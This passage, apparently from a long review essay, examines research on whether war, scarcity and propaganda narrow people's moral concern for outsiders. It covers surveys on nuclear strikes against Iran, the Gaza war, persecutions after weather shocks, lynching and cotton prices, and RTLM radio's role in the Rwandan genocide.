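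Someone who approves of the smaller attack to save 20,000 soldiers is counting each soldier as worth at least 5 Iranian civilians, and someone who approves of the larger attack is counting each as worth at least 100. Approval didn't fall when the number of civilian deaths rose twentyfold, so many people can't have been weighing lives at all. Sagan and Valentino think the higher toll led people to justify the attack by calling it retribution or by saying that Iranian civilians shared their government's guilt. War on the Rocks quotes a respondent who expressed a wish to punish rather than a judgment of military necessity, recalling people dancing in the streets after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

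*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) used the same scenario with 2,957 Americans but varied how many soldiers would die if the ground war went on. When the scenario mentioned no American deaths, about 14 percent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. With 40,000 soldiers at risk, 50 percent did. Support for killing 2 million rose less, from about 15 to 36 percent.

This increase doesn't by itself show that Iranians came to matter less. Suppose a woman always counts one American soldier as equal to three Iranian civilians. Without any change in her concern for Iranians, she would reject the smaller strike to save 20,000 soldiers, whom she counts as 60,000 civilians, and accept it to save 40,000, whom she counts as 120,000.

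Other answers suggest that some people gave Iranians almost no weight. The researchers asked about eight opinions they linked to punitiveness, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. More than 40 percent of those who held at least five of these opinions would have killed 100,000 or even 2 million civilians to save 100 soldiers. Women supported the strikes more often than men in every version of the scenario that gave a number of American deaths, but less often when it mentioned only political tension at home. Concern for the soldiers, rather than hostility toward Iranians, probably explains the women's answers.

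Support for a nuclear strike also depended on which options people were given. Of those who first had to choose between a ground war and a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million Iranians, 27.6 percent chose the strike. When the researchers added a strike that would kill 100,000, the share who chose one of the two strikes rose to 40 percent. Some called the smaller strike a bargain. Their concern for Iranians presumably hadn't fallen in the few minutes between the two questions.

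Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, argue that Sagan and Valentino's survey made Americans look more callous than they are, because respondents had to choose between a bloody invasion and a bombing that would massacre a city's people. According to UMass Amherst's *Americans Would Oppose War Crimes in a War with Iran*, most people who could answer in their own words rejected both and proposed negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets. More than 80 percent agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack. People first asked to think about law and ethics were much less likely to approve of the bombing.

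The survey may also have changed the attitudes it was meant to measure. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen found in *Breaking Bad?* that people were more likely to call such bombing legal if they had just considered the Iran scenario. A government that wanted to bomb a city could narrow the public's choices as the survey did, by presenting the attack as the only alternative to heavy losses. Given the criticism, the 60 percent is a poor estimate of what Americans ordinarily think, but a more plausible one of what they might accept if nobody mentioned other options.

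The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, starting a war. The Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War* reports that 55 percent of Americans considered it morally unacceptable to strike electricity, fuel or water systems used mostly by civilians, although 51 percent of Republicans considered it acceptable. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say the Iran War Is Bad for the United States*, 57 percent said the administration had not done enough to limit Iranian civilian casualties. These answers partly reflect what people think of the president. The war had killed only 13 American service members when the Institute published its survey, so the survey didn't test what Americans would accept if thousands were dying.

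### Israelis and Palestinians during the 2014 Gaza war

In *The enemy as animal*, Bruneau and Kteily (2017) surveyed 521 Israelis and 354 Palestinians from the West Bank in August 2014, during a war in Gaza. On the "Ascent of Man" scale, Israelis rated Palestinians an average of 40 points below their own group, and Palestinians rated Israelis 37 points below theirs. The Israeli ratings were lower than any previously recorded with the scale, including American ratings of ISIS.

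Bruneau and Kteily also asked the Israelis how many Palestinian civilians it would be acceptable to kill to save one wounded Israeli soldier. They could give any number from 0 to 1,000. Half chose 1,000, but a quarter answered 26 or fewer, so hardly anyone's answer was close to the average of 575. The people who chose 1,000 may have meant that no number would be too many.

The Palestinians answered a different question because they had no comparable military power. They judged whether it would be right to save four Israeli children by letting one Palestinian man die. Their answers averaged close to the midpoint between completely right and completely wrong. On a 100-point scale, they rated their compassion for Palestinians who had suffered in the conflict 74 points higher than their compassion for Israelis who had. They also reported more hatred and anger than the Israelis did, but they were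 more willing to negotiate.

Neither sample represented its whole population. As Bruneau and Kteily acknowledge, the survey also has no peacetime comparison, so it can't show how much of this hostility the 2014 war produced and how much came from decades of conflict. The surveys by Landry, Ghezae and colleagues during the later wars in Gaza and Ukraine have the same limitation.

Polls by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that about a third of Ukrainians had a good opinion of Russia just before the full-scale invasion of February 2022, and 2 percent did that May. The later poll could not reach people in newly occupied areas, but that can't account for so large a drop. The drop doesn't prove that Ukrainians became less concerned for Russia's people. Ukrainians had learned something about Russia from the invasion, and someone can loathe a government and still think it wrong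 to shell the civilians who live under it.

### More generosity at home

War can also make people kinder to those around them. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer et al., 2016) reviewed nearly 20 studies using surveys and experiments from more than 40 countries. People who had been through more wartime violence tended to join more local groups, take more part in community life and behave more generously in experiments, often years after the fighting ended. In northern Uganda, for example, young men who had been abducted by rebels were later more likely to vote than those who had not been.

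Victims of violence might have differed from other people beforehand, since armed groups may target community leaders. Bauer and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain the whole pattern, partly because the pattern also appears where the violence was fairly indiscriminate.

The extra generosity seems to go mainly to people's own group, though Bauer and colleagues call the evidence for this only suggestive. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had children in Georgia and adults in Sierra Leone divide rewards between themselves and someone else. People whom war had affected most during childhood or youth shared more equally with members of their own group, but not with outsiders. The outsiders were people from a distant school or village, not former enemies, so the study provides little evidence about hatred of the other side. It also compared people within each country,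 so it would miss any change that the war had caused in everyone.

Generosity toward one's own group and indifference or hostility toward others are together called *parochial altruism*. The combination is an evolutionary puzzle because people who make sacrifices for their group should leave fewer descendants than those who let others do it, and people who are hostile to outsiders lose chances to trade. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, used a mathematical model to show how each trait could help the other survive.

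In the model, every person is either altruistic or selfish, and either tolerant or parochial. Altruists contribute to something their whole group shares. If an altruist in a group of 20 contributes 1 unit and this produces 2 units for the group, each member receives 0.1, which leaves the altruist 0.9 worse off. Selfish people therefore do better than altruists in the same group.

Next, each group meets another. If the groups are mostly tolerant, the meeting is usually peaceful and their tolerant members benefit. Hostility becomes more likely as the number of parochial people rises. Only people who are both parochial and altruistic will fight, because fighting requires hostility toward the other group and a willingness to risk one's life for one's own group. The side with more fighters usually wins, and its descendants replace many of the losers. Fighters thus do worse than others in their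 group, and some die in battle, but their traits can still spread if groups with many fighters win often enough.

Choi and Bowles simulated the model for thousands of generations. Neither altruism nor parochialism could spread by itself, because selfish people exploited the sacrifices of tolerant altruists, and selfish parochials gave up trade but won no wars. The two traits could become common when they occurred together. The simulated populations spent most of their time either largely at peace, with many tolerant, selfish people, or often at war, with many parochial altruists.

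The model shows only that war could have favored parochial altruism. The result depends on how often early humans fought and how many died, which archaeologists dispute. Selection over thousands of generations can't explain why opinion changes within months of an invasion, unless people inherited a readiness to respond to threats, as Buchanan and Powell suggest. People whose homes have been destroyed also need their neighbors more, which may be a simpler explanation for some of what Bauer and colleagues found. The American soldiers show that devotion to one's own side doesn't require much hatred. In the model, only people with both traits fight, but an army can draft people who have just one or neither.

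### How American concern for the Japanese recovered

American hostility toward the Japanese eased soon after Japan surrendered in August 1945. In July, 56 percent of Americans with an opinion thought the Japanese would always want war. That share fell to 49 percent in November and 37 percent the following May. Between July and September, the share who held the Japanese people at least partly responsible for wartime cruelties fell from 57 to 44 percent. But in a poll published that December, 56 percent still said that most Japanese were naturally cruel.

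The longer record, from the Los Angeles Times' *A Sunday in December* and Gallup's *Americans' Views of Canada, Great Britain Drop to New Lows* (2026), is about opinion of Japan in general.

| Year | Friendly or favorable to Japan |
|---|---|
| 1949 | 34% |
| 1951 | 51% |
| 1985 | 87% |
| 1991 | 62% |
| 2026 | 85% |

The 2026 figure was the highest for any of the 21 countries in the poll. But such ratings are only loosely related to moral concern. Republicans' favorable rating of Canada fell from 85 to 62 percent in one year amid disputes over trade and President Trump's remarks about making it the 51st state, and presumably few of them had come to care less whether Canadians live or die. Trade rivalry probably also explains much of the lower figure for Japan in 1991.

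The polls can't prove what caused the first improvement, but its timing rules out some explanations. By May 1946 no new generation had grown up, and Japan was not yet an ally or an important trading partner. But Japan could no longer attack anyone, and Americans had come to put more of the blame on its military leaders, whom an Allied court began to try that month. Alliance and trade could have contributed to the later gains. Buchanan and Powell's theory fits the early recovery best, because people became less hostile as soon as the danger had passed, before arguments for wider concern had much time to change their minds.

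The war seems to have led most Americans to accept killing the Japanese without losing all moral concern for them. In February 1944, 40 percent wanted to treat the people of Japan kindly after the war. In August 1945, 85 percent approved of the atomic bombings. Unless opinion changed a great deal in between, many people held both views, accepting the killing of Japanese civilians during the war but expecting to help the survivors afterward. People can stop accepting such killing once the fighting ends, which helps explain why attitudes softened so fast. The 13 percent who wanted to kill all Japanese people held a much more extreme view.

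Americans have also become less sure that the atomic bombings of Japan were right. Approval had fallen to 53 percent by 1990. In 2025, when Pew Research Center offered "not sure" as an answer, 35 percent said the bombings were justified and 31 percent said they were not. Yet Sagan and Valentino found majority approval for a nuclear attack on an Iranian city. Regaining concern for one enemy evidently doesn't lead people to extend it to the next, at least when they believe that thousands of their own soldiers would otherwise die.

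Israelis and Palestinians have had no comparable end to their conflict. The 2014 war ended in a ceasefire that left each side able to attack the other, and neither has agreed to blame only a few leaders for what happened. If American attitudes could soften within a year because the enemy was no longer able to attack and only a few leaders were blamed, there is little reason to expect the same after a ceasefire in Gaza.

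## Whether scarcity narrows concern

If Buchanan and Powell are right that wide concern depends on security, people should care less about outsiders when food, money or land runs short, since hunger and unemployment can threaten people even when no enemy does. But scarcity narrows concern only if people give outsiders' interests less weight relative to their own. A drop in giving doesn't by itself show this, because people may simply have less to give.

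"Scarcity" can mean several things, and each could narrow concern differently. In a fishing town where some foreign families have settled, an *absolute shortage* would mean that the town can't catch enough to eat. Feeding the newcomers may then mean that a local child goes hungry, and people who keep facing that choice may stop thinking of the newcomers' hunger as their problem. A *sudden loss* leaves people with less than they are used to, even if they still have enough. If the catch falls by a third, the townspeople may be angry and look for someone to blame.

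*Inequality* concerns what people have compared with others. If the boat owners get rich and their crews don't, the crews may stop trusting people in general and feel that they owe strangers nothing. A *zero-sum belief* is the belief that one group can gain only if another loses. People can hold it even while the catch is growing, and those who do see every job a newcomer gets as one taken from a local.

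Conflicts over resources can reduce concern for animals too. Crimston and colleagues' review cites evidence that people are more likely to deny a being moral standing when its needs conflict with their own, for example when they want to use the land it lives on.

### Recession slideshows and mixed-race faces

Experimenters can't make people poor, so they usually remind them of poverty. *The Effect of Resource Scarcity on the Categorization of Biracial Faces*, in The Jury Expert, describes how Rodeheffer, Hill and Lord (2012) tested whether such reminders affect whom White Americans count as members of their own race. They showed 71 White students a slideshow, supposedly from the New York Times website, about either a recession or a booming economy. The students then looked at 20 faces, each a blend of a Black face and a White one, and said whether "Black" or "White" described it more accurately.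 Those who had seen the recession slides called 9.35 faces Black on average, and the others called 7.82 Black (d = 0.51).

In a second experiment, 81 White students solved word puzzles before sorting faces by race. Those whose puzzles included words such as "debt" called an average of 9.78 faces Black, compared with 7.39 after neutral puzzles and 7.62 after puzzles about abundance. The puzzles were assigned at random, so they probably caused the difference. But sorting faces is only loosely related to moral concern, since a student who calls a face Black may care just as much about the person.

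Krosch and Amodio (2014), in *Economic scarcity alters the perception of race*, tried to link perceptions of race to economic scarcity. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When People Are Stressed Financially, Their Racial Biases Escalate*, 70 mostly white participants in the first of four studies rated their agreement with statements such as "When blacks make economic gains, whites lose out economically". Those who agreed more strongly needed fewer Black features before they called a blended face Black. In the second study, words about scarcity flashed on a screen for a fiftieth of a second had a similar effect, but neutral words and unpleasant words unrelated to scarcity did not.

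The third study produced pictures of how people imagined a Black face. Participants sorted faces covered in random visual noise, and the researchers combined their choices into one image for those in a scarcity condition and another for the rest. The scarcity image looked darker and more stereotypical. In the fourth study, people dividing money gave less to the person in the scarcity image than to the person in the other image. This suggests that people give less to someone who looks more stereotypically Black. It doesn't show that people give less to Black recipients when they feel short of money, because the researchers varied the picture and not the giver's situation.

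Krosch, Tyler and Amodio (2017), in *Race and Recession*, tested that more directly. When the money to be divided seemed scarce, participants with little inner motivation to avoid prejudice gave less to Black recipients than to White ones, while strongly motivated participants gave more to Black recipients. The pattern was strongest when people could think about their decision. The bias against Black recipients appeared even when giving to one person took nothing from another. Scarcity seems to have brought out people's existing attitudes rather than narrowing everyone's concern.

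There are good reasons to doubt the whole method. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, repeated 20 published experiments on the psychology of scarcity with two and a half times as many participants. Only four gave significant results, mostly about how people with tight budgets make financial decisions. One of the 20 was about generosity. In its repetition, according to FORRT's *On the Psychology of Scarcity*, people's general preference for sharing predicted their answers, but reminders of scarcity had no overall effect (p = .90). *Four Failures to Demonstrate that Scarcity Magnifies Preference for Familiarity* reports four preregistered studies that did not find that scarcity makes people cling to what they know, which is another way it might turn them against strangers.

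In one study, real hardship didn't affect how Brazilians sorted faces by race during the Covid-19 pandemic. Antunes, Gonçalves and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Economic Scarcity on Race Perception*, tested 136 people who had received government emergency aid and 135 who had not. The two groups drew the line between White and Black faces in about the same place. People with more prejudiced views needed to see more Black features before they called a face Black.

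The Brazilian study doesn't settle the question for the United States. Two-fifths of the participants described themselves as Black or brown, so a Black face was not an outgroup face for many of them. The aid used as a sign of hardship may also have relieved some of that hardship. But the study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect somewhat smaller than the one Rodeheffer, Hill and Lord reported.

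### Herders with good and bad pasture

Some people live with scarcity for decades. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013), in *Resource scarcity, spite and cooperation*, compared 120 herders in southern Namibia, half from an area with little grass and half from one with much more. All belonged to the Nama ethnic group, and nearly all owned livestock.

The herders played two games for money. In one, each received 10 Namibian dollars, about a quarter of a day's wage, and could pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 of an anonymous partner's. Nobody could gain by doing this. In the other, groups of three could put money into a common pot. Each member received 50 cents for every dollar in the pot, so the group earned the most if everyone gave everything, but each member earned the most by giving nothing.

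| | Scarce pasture | Better pasture |
|---|---|---|
| Plant growth per hectare in a season | under 100 kg | 400 to 800 kg |
| Destroyed the partner's money | 40% | 23% |
| Destroyed it without expecting the partner to do the same | 22% | 7% |
| Average share put in the common pot | 47% | 45% |

Herders with poor pasture were more willing to harm a partner but no less willing to cooperate. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when everyone can gain, but worry more about falling behind when cooperation would gain them nothing.

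Pasture quality is better than income for testing whether scarcity causes spite, because spite could help make someone poor but can't change the soil. Herders also need permission to settle elsewhere, so spiteful people probably hadn't gathered in the dry area. The difference in destruction remained after Prediger and colleagues controlled for herd size, so low income alone probably doesn't explain it. However, the study compared only two areas, and the difference amounts to ten people. The partners were also fellow herders, so the study found less goodwill toward neighbors and provides little evidence about attitudes toward outsiders.

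The herders had enough to live on. As an example of what might happen to people who don't, Prediger and colleagues mention the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's 1972 account of the Ik in Uganda. Turnbull wrote that the Ik stopped helping each other during a severe famine. Decades later, Townsend and colleagues found in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (2020) that the Ik shared money in an experiment about as generously as people elsewhere. If Turnbull described the famine accurately, the Ik either still cared about each other during it but couldn't act on that concern, or regained their concern when they had food again.

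### Cold summers, droughts and floods

*Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks* (Anderson, Johnson and Koyama, 2017) examines whether Jews were persecuted more often after cold growing seasons, which could cause harvests to fail. It uses records of 1,366 persecutions, including expulsions and killings, in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800, along with estimates of each city's growing-season temperatures. In an ordinary five-year period, a city had about a 2 percent chance of a persecution. After five unusually cold years (one standard deviation below average), the chance rose by 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

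Persecution can't affect the weather, so cold summers must have led to the persecution of Jews, unless something else varied with both. The study doesn't show how the cold led to persecution. Hungry townspeople may have blamed Jews for the bad harvest. A ruler short of tax revenue may have expelled them to seize their property, or a weak one may have lost the power to protect them. The effect was strongest where the soil was poor and the state was weak, which fits all three explanations.

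Even after a cold spell, about 97 percent of cities had no persecution in a given five-year period. Most Christians in medieval Europe already had little concern for Jews, so a bad harvest may have removed a restraint on violence without changing what people felt. A list of attacks can't show whether people also came to accept weaker reasons for killing.

The economist Edward Miguel (2005), in *Poverty and Witch Killing*, used a similar design in a rural district of Tanzania. Over eleven years, murders of supposed witches were about twice as common in years of drought or flood as in other years, while other murders did not increase. The victims were mostly elderly women, and the killers were mostly their relatives. Prediger and colleagues point out that the killers didn't have to fear being shunned, and that people there seem to have seen the killings as a legitimate way to protect the community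 in very hard times.

C. S. Lewis distinguished changes in values from changes in factual belief, and by that test this might not be a contraction. Someone who sincerely thinks that a witch has stopped the rain may kill her to save everyone else. But people in the district also blamed witches for disease, and Miguel found no similar rise in killings after epidemics. This suggests that the killings were partly about how many people a family had to feed. If so, the belief in witchcraft served as an excuse, and families valued an old woman's life less when they were short of food. She was a member of the family, so scarcity can also reduce concern for people near the center of the moral circle.

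### Cotton prices and lynching

The best-known historical study of hardship and prejudice provides weaker evidence than the studies based on weather. The psychologists Carl Hovland and Robert Sears (1940) compared the number of lynchings in the American South between 1882 and 1930 with the value of the cotton crop. Lynchings of Black people were more common in years when cotton was worth less, with correlations as strong as about −0.7. Hovland and Sears thought that farmers who lost money became frustrated and, because they couldn't attack the market, attacked people who couldn't fight back.

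Over those five decades, lynchings also became much rarer and cotton generally became more valuable for other reasons, and any two things that move steadily in opposite directions will be correlated. Hovland and Sears tried to remove these trends by measuring each year's figures against a straight line, but critics objected that lynching hadn't declined in a straight line.

Green, Glaser and Rich (1998), in *From Lynching to Gay Bashing*, found that the link between economic hardship and lynching disappeared when they added the years of the Great Depression. If hardship had driven lynching, the collapse of the cotton market after 1929 should have produced a long wave of lynchings. The Tuskegee Institute's standard count recorded 28 lynchings of people of all races in 1933, compared with 230 in 1892. Green, Glaser and Rich also studied hate crimes in New York City from 1987 to 1995 and found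 no reliable link to unemployment, whichever group was the target.

Hardship may still have contributed. Beck and Tolnay (1990), whom Rodeheffer, Hill and Lord cite, also found more lynching in the Deep South when cotton prices were low. By the 1930s, many Black people had moved north and more Southern officials opposed lynching, which could have hidden the effect of falling prices. But if hardship contributed in one period and not in another, its effect must depend on something else. Green, Glaser and Rich suggest that anger over a loss may fade quickly, and that few prominent politicians blamed the groups the victims belonged to for the state of the economy.

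### Trust and inequality in 36 countries

Unlike the studies described so far, *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2022) measured the moral circle as a whole. It used the Moral Expansiveness Scale to survey 6,665 people at universities in 36 countries. The average score was 45.93 out of 90. Within countries, people scored lower if they trusted others less, thought the social fabric was breaking down, or saw a wider gap between rich and poor. Kirkland and colleagues propose that a visible gap in wealth reduces trust, and that people with little trust find it harder to care about strangers.

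These links were weak. The strongest was with trust, where each additional unit was associated with an increase of less than one point on the 90-point scale. Actual income inequality (measured by the Gini coefficient), national wealth and homicide rates were unrelated to the scores. These results fit poorly with the view that wide concern depends on safety and plenty, although university students may feel fairly secure even in a poor or violent country.

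The survey measured everything at once, so it can't show what caused what. Trust may widen concern, but people with wide concern may also trust others more because they think well of them. A third factor, such as depression, could also explain the pattern if it makes people trust others less, see society as falling apart and feel little for distant beings. Researchers could separate these possibilities by following the same people through a change in trust, or by randomly varying how unequal a society appears to them. Kirkland and colleagues call for such work. They also analyzed only total scores, so their results don't show whether mistrustful people cared less about foreigners, forests or both.

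In a larger survey, by contrast, people who placed themselves lower on the social ladder reported slightly larger moral circles, as did people in more unequal countries. *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality* describes this survey, which covered about 50,000 people in 67 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The two surveys used different questions, and the second asked about people's own rank rather than the gap between rich and poor. Both relied on self-reports. Together they give little reason to think that inequality reliably narrows concern.

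### When another group's gain looks like a loss

Someone who thinks foreigners can prosper only if citizens lose has a reason to oppose helping foreigners in good times as well as bad. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences*, asked 20,400 Americans whether gains for one group mean losses for another in four cases: ethnic groups, citizens and immigrants, trading countries, and rich and poor. People who thought so in one case tended to think so in the others.

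People who thought in zero-sum terms were more likely to want tighter limits on immigration, but also more likely to support redistribution to the poor and affirmative action for women and racial minorities. So zero-sum beliefs don't always narrow concern. Someone who thinks the rich got their money at the expense of the poor may feel a greater obligation to the poor. Zero-sum beliefs seem to make conflicts between groups matter more, and people's other views determine whose side they take.

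People whose families had moved up economically over several generations were less likely to see life as zero-sum, as were people with recent immigrant ancestors, while people whose ancestors had been enslaved were more likely to see it that way. The survey answers can't have caused these earlier experiences, but other things passed down in families could explain the link. If growing up without visible progress makes people think in zero-sum terms, long stagnation could do more than a short recession to make them see outsiders as rivals. The effect would appear slowly, as each generation reached adulthood.

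### Disasters and generosity among the poor

Earthquakes and floods cause sudden losses, yet people often respond by helping each other. Cassar, Healy and von Kessler (2017) ran experiments with Thai villagers more than four years after the 2004 tsunami and found that those it had affected were more trusting than others. As with cooperation after war, one explanation is that people learned how much they needed their neighbors.

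Few researchers have measurements from before a disaster, but Li and colleagues (2013) happened to be studying how children in Sichuan, China, shared with others before the 2008 earthquake. A month after the earthquake, nine-year-olds gave away more than children of that age had before, and six-year-olds gave less. Three years later, sharing in both age groups had returned to its level before the earthquake.

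Solidarity of this sort can exclude people. After an earthquake destroyed much of Tokyo and Yokohama in September 1923, rumors spread that Koreans were setting fires and poisoning wells. By most estimates, vigilantes, police and soldiers killed several thousand Koreans, during the same days that many Japanese survivors were helping each other. Korea was then a Japanese colony, and many Japanese already despised Korean migrants, so they readily believed the rumors.

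The evidence on poverty and generosity is mixed. Piff and colleagues (2010), in *Having Less, Giving More*, reported four studies in which Americans of lower social class were more generous or helpful than those of higher class. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015) examined much larger and more representative surveys, mostly from Germany and the United States, and usually found the opposite, with richer people more likely to give to charity and to volunteer.

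Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop deliberately misdelivered envelopes, some visibly containing cash, to rich and poor households in a Dutch city. The rich households returned more of them. But once the researchers accounted for how much more the money was worth to a poor household, and for the strain of running short before payday, they found no sign that rich and poor differed in how much they cared about others.

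Similar caution applies to *COVID-19—Related Assault on Asians*, which reports that people in the United States and India who were in economic hardship gave less support to compensating the victims of such assaults and punishing the attackers. Without a comparison with victims from the respondents' own group, this could reflect less willingness to act for anyone rather than less concern for Asians. According to *When resources run short*, scarcity makes people less willing to punish wrongdoers on a stranger's behalf, perhaps partly because they have less to spend on it.

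### When scarcity turns people against outsiders

Shortage alone doesn't seem to narrow concern for outsiders. It is more likely to do so when people believe a particular group is taking what they lack or has caused the loss. That would explain why survivors in Tokyo attacked Koreans, and why unemployment in New York had no reliable effect on hate crime. But few of these studies measured blame directly, so this explanation rests mostly on comparing cases that also differ in other ways.

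The effect of scarcity also depends on existing attitudes toward a group and on how well the group is protected. In the experiments by Krosch, Tyler and Amodio, scarcity reduced gifts to Black recipients only among people who had little wish to avoid prejudice. In medieval Europe, cold weather was most dangerous for Jews where states were weak. A group that most people respect and the law protects may therefore keep its standing through a recession, even if a milder one badly harms a group without that respect and protection.

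Near starvation, people's concern for others can decline generally, without anyone blaming or turning against outsiders. Families in Tanzania apparently turned on their own elderly relatives, and Turnbull described the Ik as abandoning each other. Some of this decline may be a change in what people are able to do rather than in what they care about. The Ik's later generosity suggests that it can reverse when people have enough to eat.

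A good test would give people the same real loss but different explanations for it. Researchers could cut participants' payments in an experiment, randomly attribute the cut to either a computer fault or another group's demands, and then measure participants' concern for that group and for uninvolved groups. If concern fell only for the blamed group, the explanation would be the cause, but if it fell for every group, the loss alone would be enough to reduce concern.

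## Whether propaganda has narrowed concern in whole populations

The rumors that set people in Tokyo against Koreans in 1923 spread within hours of the earthquake. Governments and political movements can also spread blame deliberately, to millions of people and for years. Researchers have measured the effects of radio and schools better than those of most other propaganda tools. Counting words in Nazi texts can't show whether anyone believed them, but economists have come closer by comparing people who could hear a broadcast with similar people who couldn't, and people who went to a Nazi school with similar people who didn't.

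Propaganda can change what people do without changing what they value. On April 1, 1933, the Nazis used the radio to call for a boycott of Jewish businesses. Suppose a woman stopped buying bread from a Jewish baker that day. She may have come to think that his livelihood didn't matter (a change in *values*). She may have felt the same about him but concluded that her neighbors now disapproved of his customers (a change in *perceived norms*). Or she may have disliked him for years and learned from the radio when others would act and that the police wouldn't object (*coordination*). Only in the first case has her moral concern clearly contracted. Perceived norms and coordination can do as much harm, but their effects may end when the neighbors or the government change course.

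### Hills between the transmitter and the village

People choose stations that suit their views, so comparing listeners with non-listeners can't show what effect the broadcasts had. Comparing regions has a similar problem, because station owners put transmitters where they expect a sympathetic audience.

Rwanda's terrain offers a way around both problems. In 1993, Hutu extremists set up a radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority during the genocide of 1994. Its main transmitter stood on a mountain in a region where hard-line politicians had their base. But Rwanda is so hilly that a ridge could block the signal to one village while another, at the same altitude and distance from the transmitter, received it. The ridge had nothing to do with what the villagers thought of Tutsis. If more people joined the killing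 in the village with reception, the broadcasts are the most likely reason.

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) applied this reasoning to 1,065 villages. It used radio engineering software to predict whether each 90-meter square of land had reception. It then compared villages within the same district, adjusting for altitude, hilliness and distance from a transmitter. The remaining differences in reception were unrelated to the other village characteristics on record, as they should be if accidental.

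Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation in the genocide by the number of people local courts later prosecuted. Full reception of the station raised that number by an estimated 62 to 69 percent compared with none. Most villages had little or no reception, so the national effect was much smaller. He attributes about 51,000 participants to the station, or roughly 10 percent of the total.

| | Militia members and organizers | Other civilians |
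|---|---|---|
| People prosecuted | 77,000 | 433,000 |
| Share attributed to RTLM | 29% | 6.5% |
| Effect of reception in neighboring villages | large | none found |

Most of RTLM's effect on militia participation came from reception in neighboring villages, which accounts for about 16,000 participants, compared with about 6,000 for reception in the participants' own villages. A village had more militia violence if people within 10 kilometers could hear RTLM, even if its own residents could not. One killer recalled that militiamen came by car from the surrounding area to lead the larger attacks and pushed the local men hard.

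The content of the broadcasts seems to have mattered, because reception of the much less extreme state station, Radio Rwanda, had no detectable effect. Prosecutions are an imperfect measure, since courts can miss the guilty and accuse the innocent. But in a household survey from 1999 and 2000, mothers had also lost more children where RTLM's reception was better, and only among families who had lived in the village during the genocide.

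### Killers who said the radio didn't move them

The political scientist Scott Straus thinks that most accounts exaggerate what the station did. His main evidence in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* is a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random from 15 prisons. When asked "Did the radio lead you to take part in the attacks?", about 85 percent of those who answered said no. Nobody named radio as the most important reason for taking part. Most said that an official, a local notable or a group of violent men had recruited them in person at home, in a bar or at a market.

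Spillovers could reconcile these answers with the village comparison. If a militia leader joined because of a broadcast and then recruited a man at a bar, that man would truthfully say that the radio hadn't moved him. The 15 percent who did blame the radio were also more likely to have led attacks and to have committed more violence. Perpetrators have reasons to lie, but few blamed the radio even though it would have been a convenient excuse.

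Straus also points out that most of the killing was over by early May, while the most inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May onward. But only four of the 34 surviving transcripts that Straus analyzed come from the weeks of heaviest killing. Straus also objects that the signal didn't reach much of the country. That is evidence against a large national effect, but not against the village comparison, which depends on patchy reception.

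Danning (2018) questions whether a map of reception shows who was listening, in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* In the 1991 census, 34 percent of households owned a radio, but only about 20 percent of people lived where the map predicts a signal. Many Rwandans farmed on slopes, where reception was better than in the valleys, and people elsewhere in Africa often took radios to the fields. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard.

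This objection could mean that the estimate is too low. If people in villages with poor predicted reception heard the station anyway, the villages differed less in exposure than the map indicates, and the comparison would normally understate the effect. It would overstate the effect only if the errors in the map were correlated with some other cause of violence. Danning suggests that terrain could have created such a correlation by influencing both the predicted signal and where families settled.

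Danning, who worked for a free-speech organization, also tested whether reception helps to predict which of two villages had more prosecutions. A model that included reception picked the right village 64.4 percent of the time, and one without it 64.5 percent. Reception could still have had a modest effect, because a real cause may add little to prediction. For example, a drug that prevents one heart attack in ten saves many lives, but knowing who took it hardly helps to predict which of two patients will have a heart attack. Danning accepts that the broadcasts probably had some effect, since RTLM sometimes told listeners where to find particular people.

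The 10 percent figure is therefore uncertain, especially the estimate for ordinary civilians. But both sides agree that the radio influenced a minority of the killers and that people recruited most of the others face to face. *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), a later version of Straus's study, still describes the effects as marginal and dependent on circumstances.

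### Hatred or permission

None of this shows that the station made Hutus care less about Tutsis. RTLM called Tutsis cockroaches, but it also made clear that the new government wanted the killing and wouldn't punish it. Killers could take their victims' property, and one told an interviewer that the work paid better than farming. Hutus who refused to take part risked being treated as accomplices of the enemy, and soldiers and militias murdered thousands of moderate Hutus. Someone who joined an attack to save his own life may have had as much concern for his Tutsi neighbors as before.

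Some results fit coordination better than a change in values. Militia violence rose little where only a small part of a village had reception and jumped where most of it did, though the estimates behind the jump are imprecise. Listeners in a well-covered village could assume that many others had heard the same call and would join in. Yanagizawa-Drott modeled this mechanism mathematically in a 2012 version of the study. Many perpetrators who told Straus that the radio hadn't moved them also said the broadcasts were meant for the authorities.

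Darryl Li interviewed perpetrators for *Echoes of violence* (2004) and thinks the broadcasts made killing seem routine and legitimate. That is a change in perceived norms, and it could have changed the values of people who went on killing for weeks. Straus found that perpetrators who listened to RTLM held more negative views of Tutsis, but they may have chosen the station because they already held those views.

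Straus argues that the radio's messages mattered only within a wider context of violence, which in Rwanda included the president's assassination and a civil war. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* notes that Yanagizawa-Drott's method can't refute this. Every village in the comparison was in the same country during the same war, so the comparison can't show what effect the broadcasts would have had in peacetime.

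### German radio before and after January 1933

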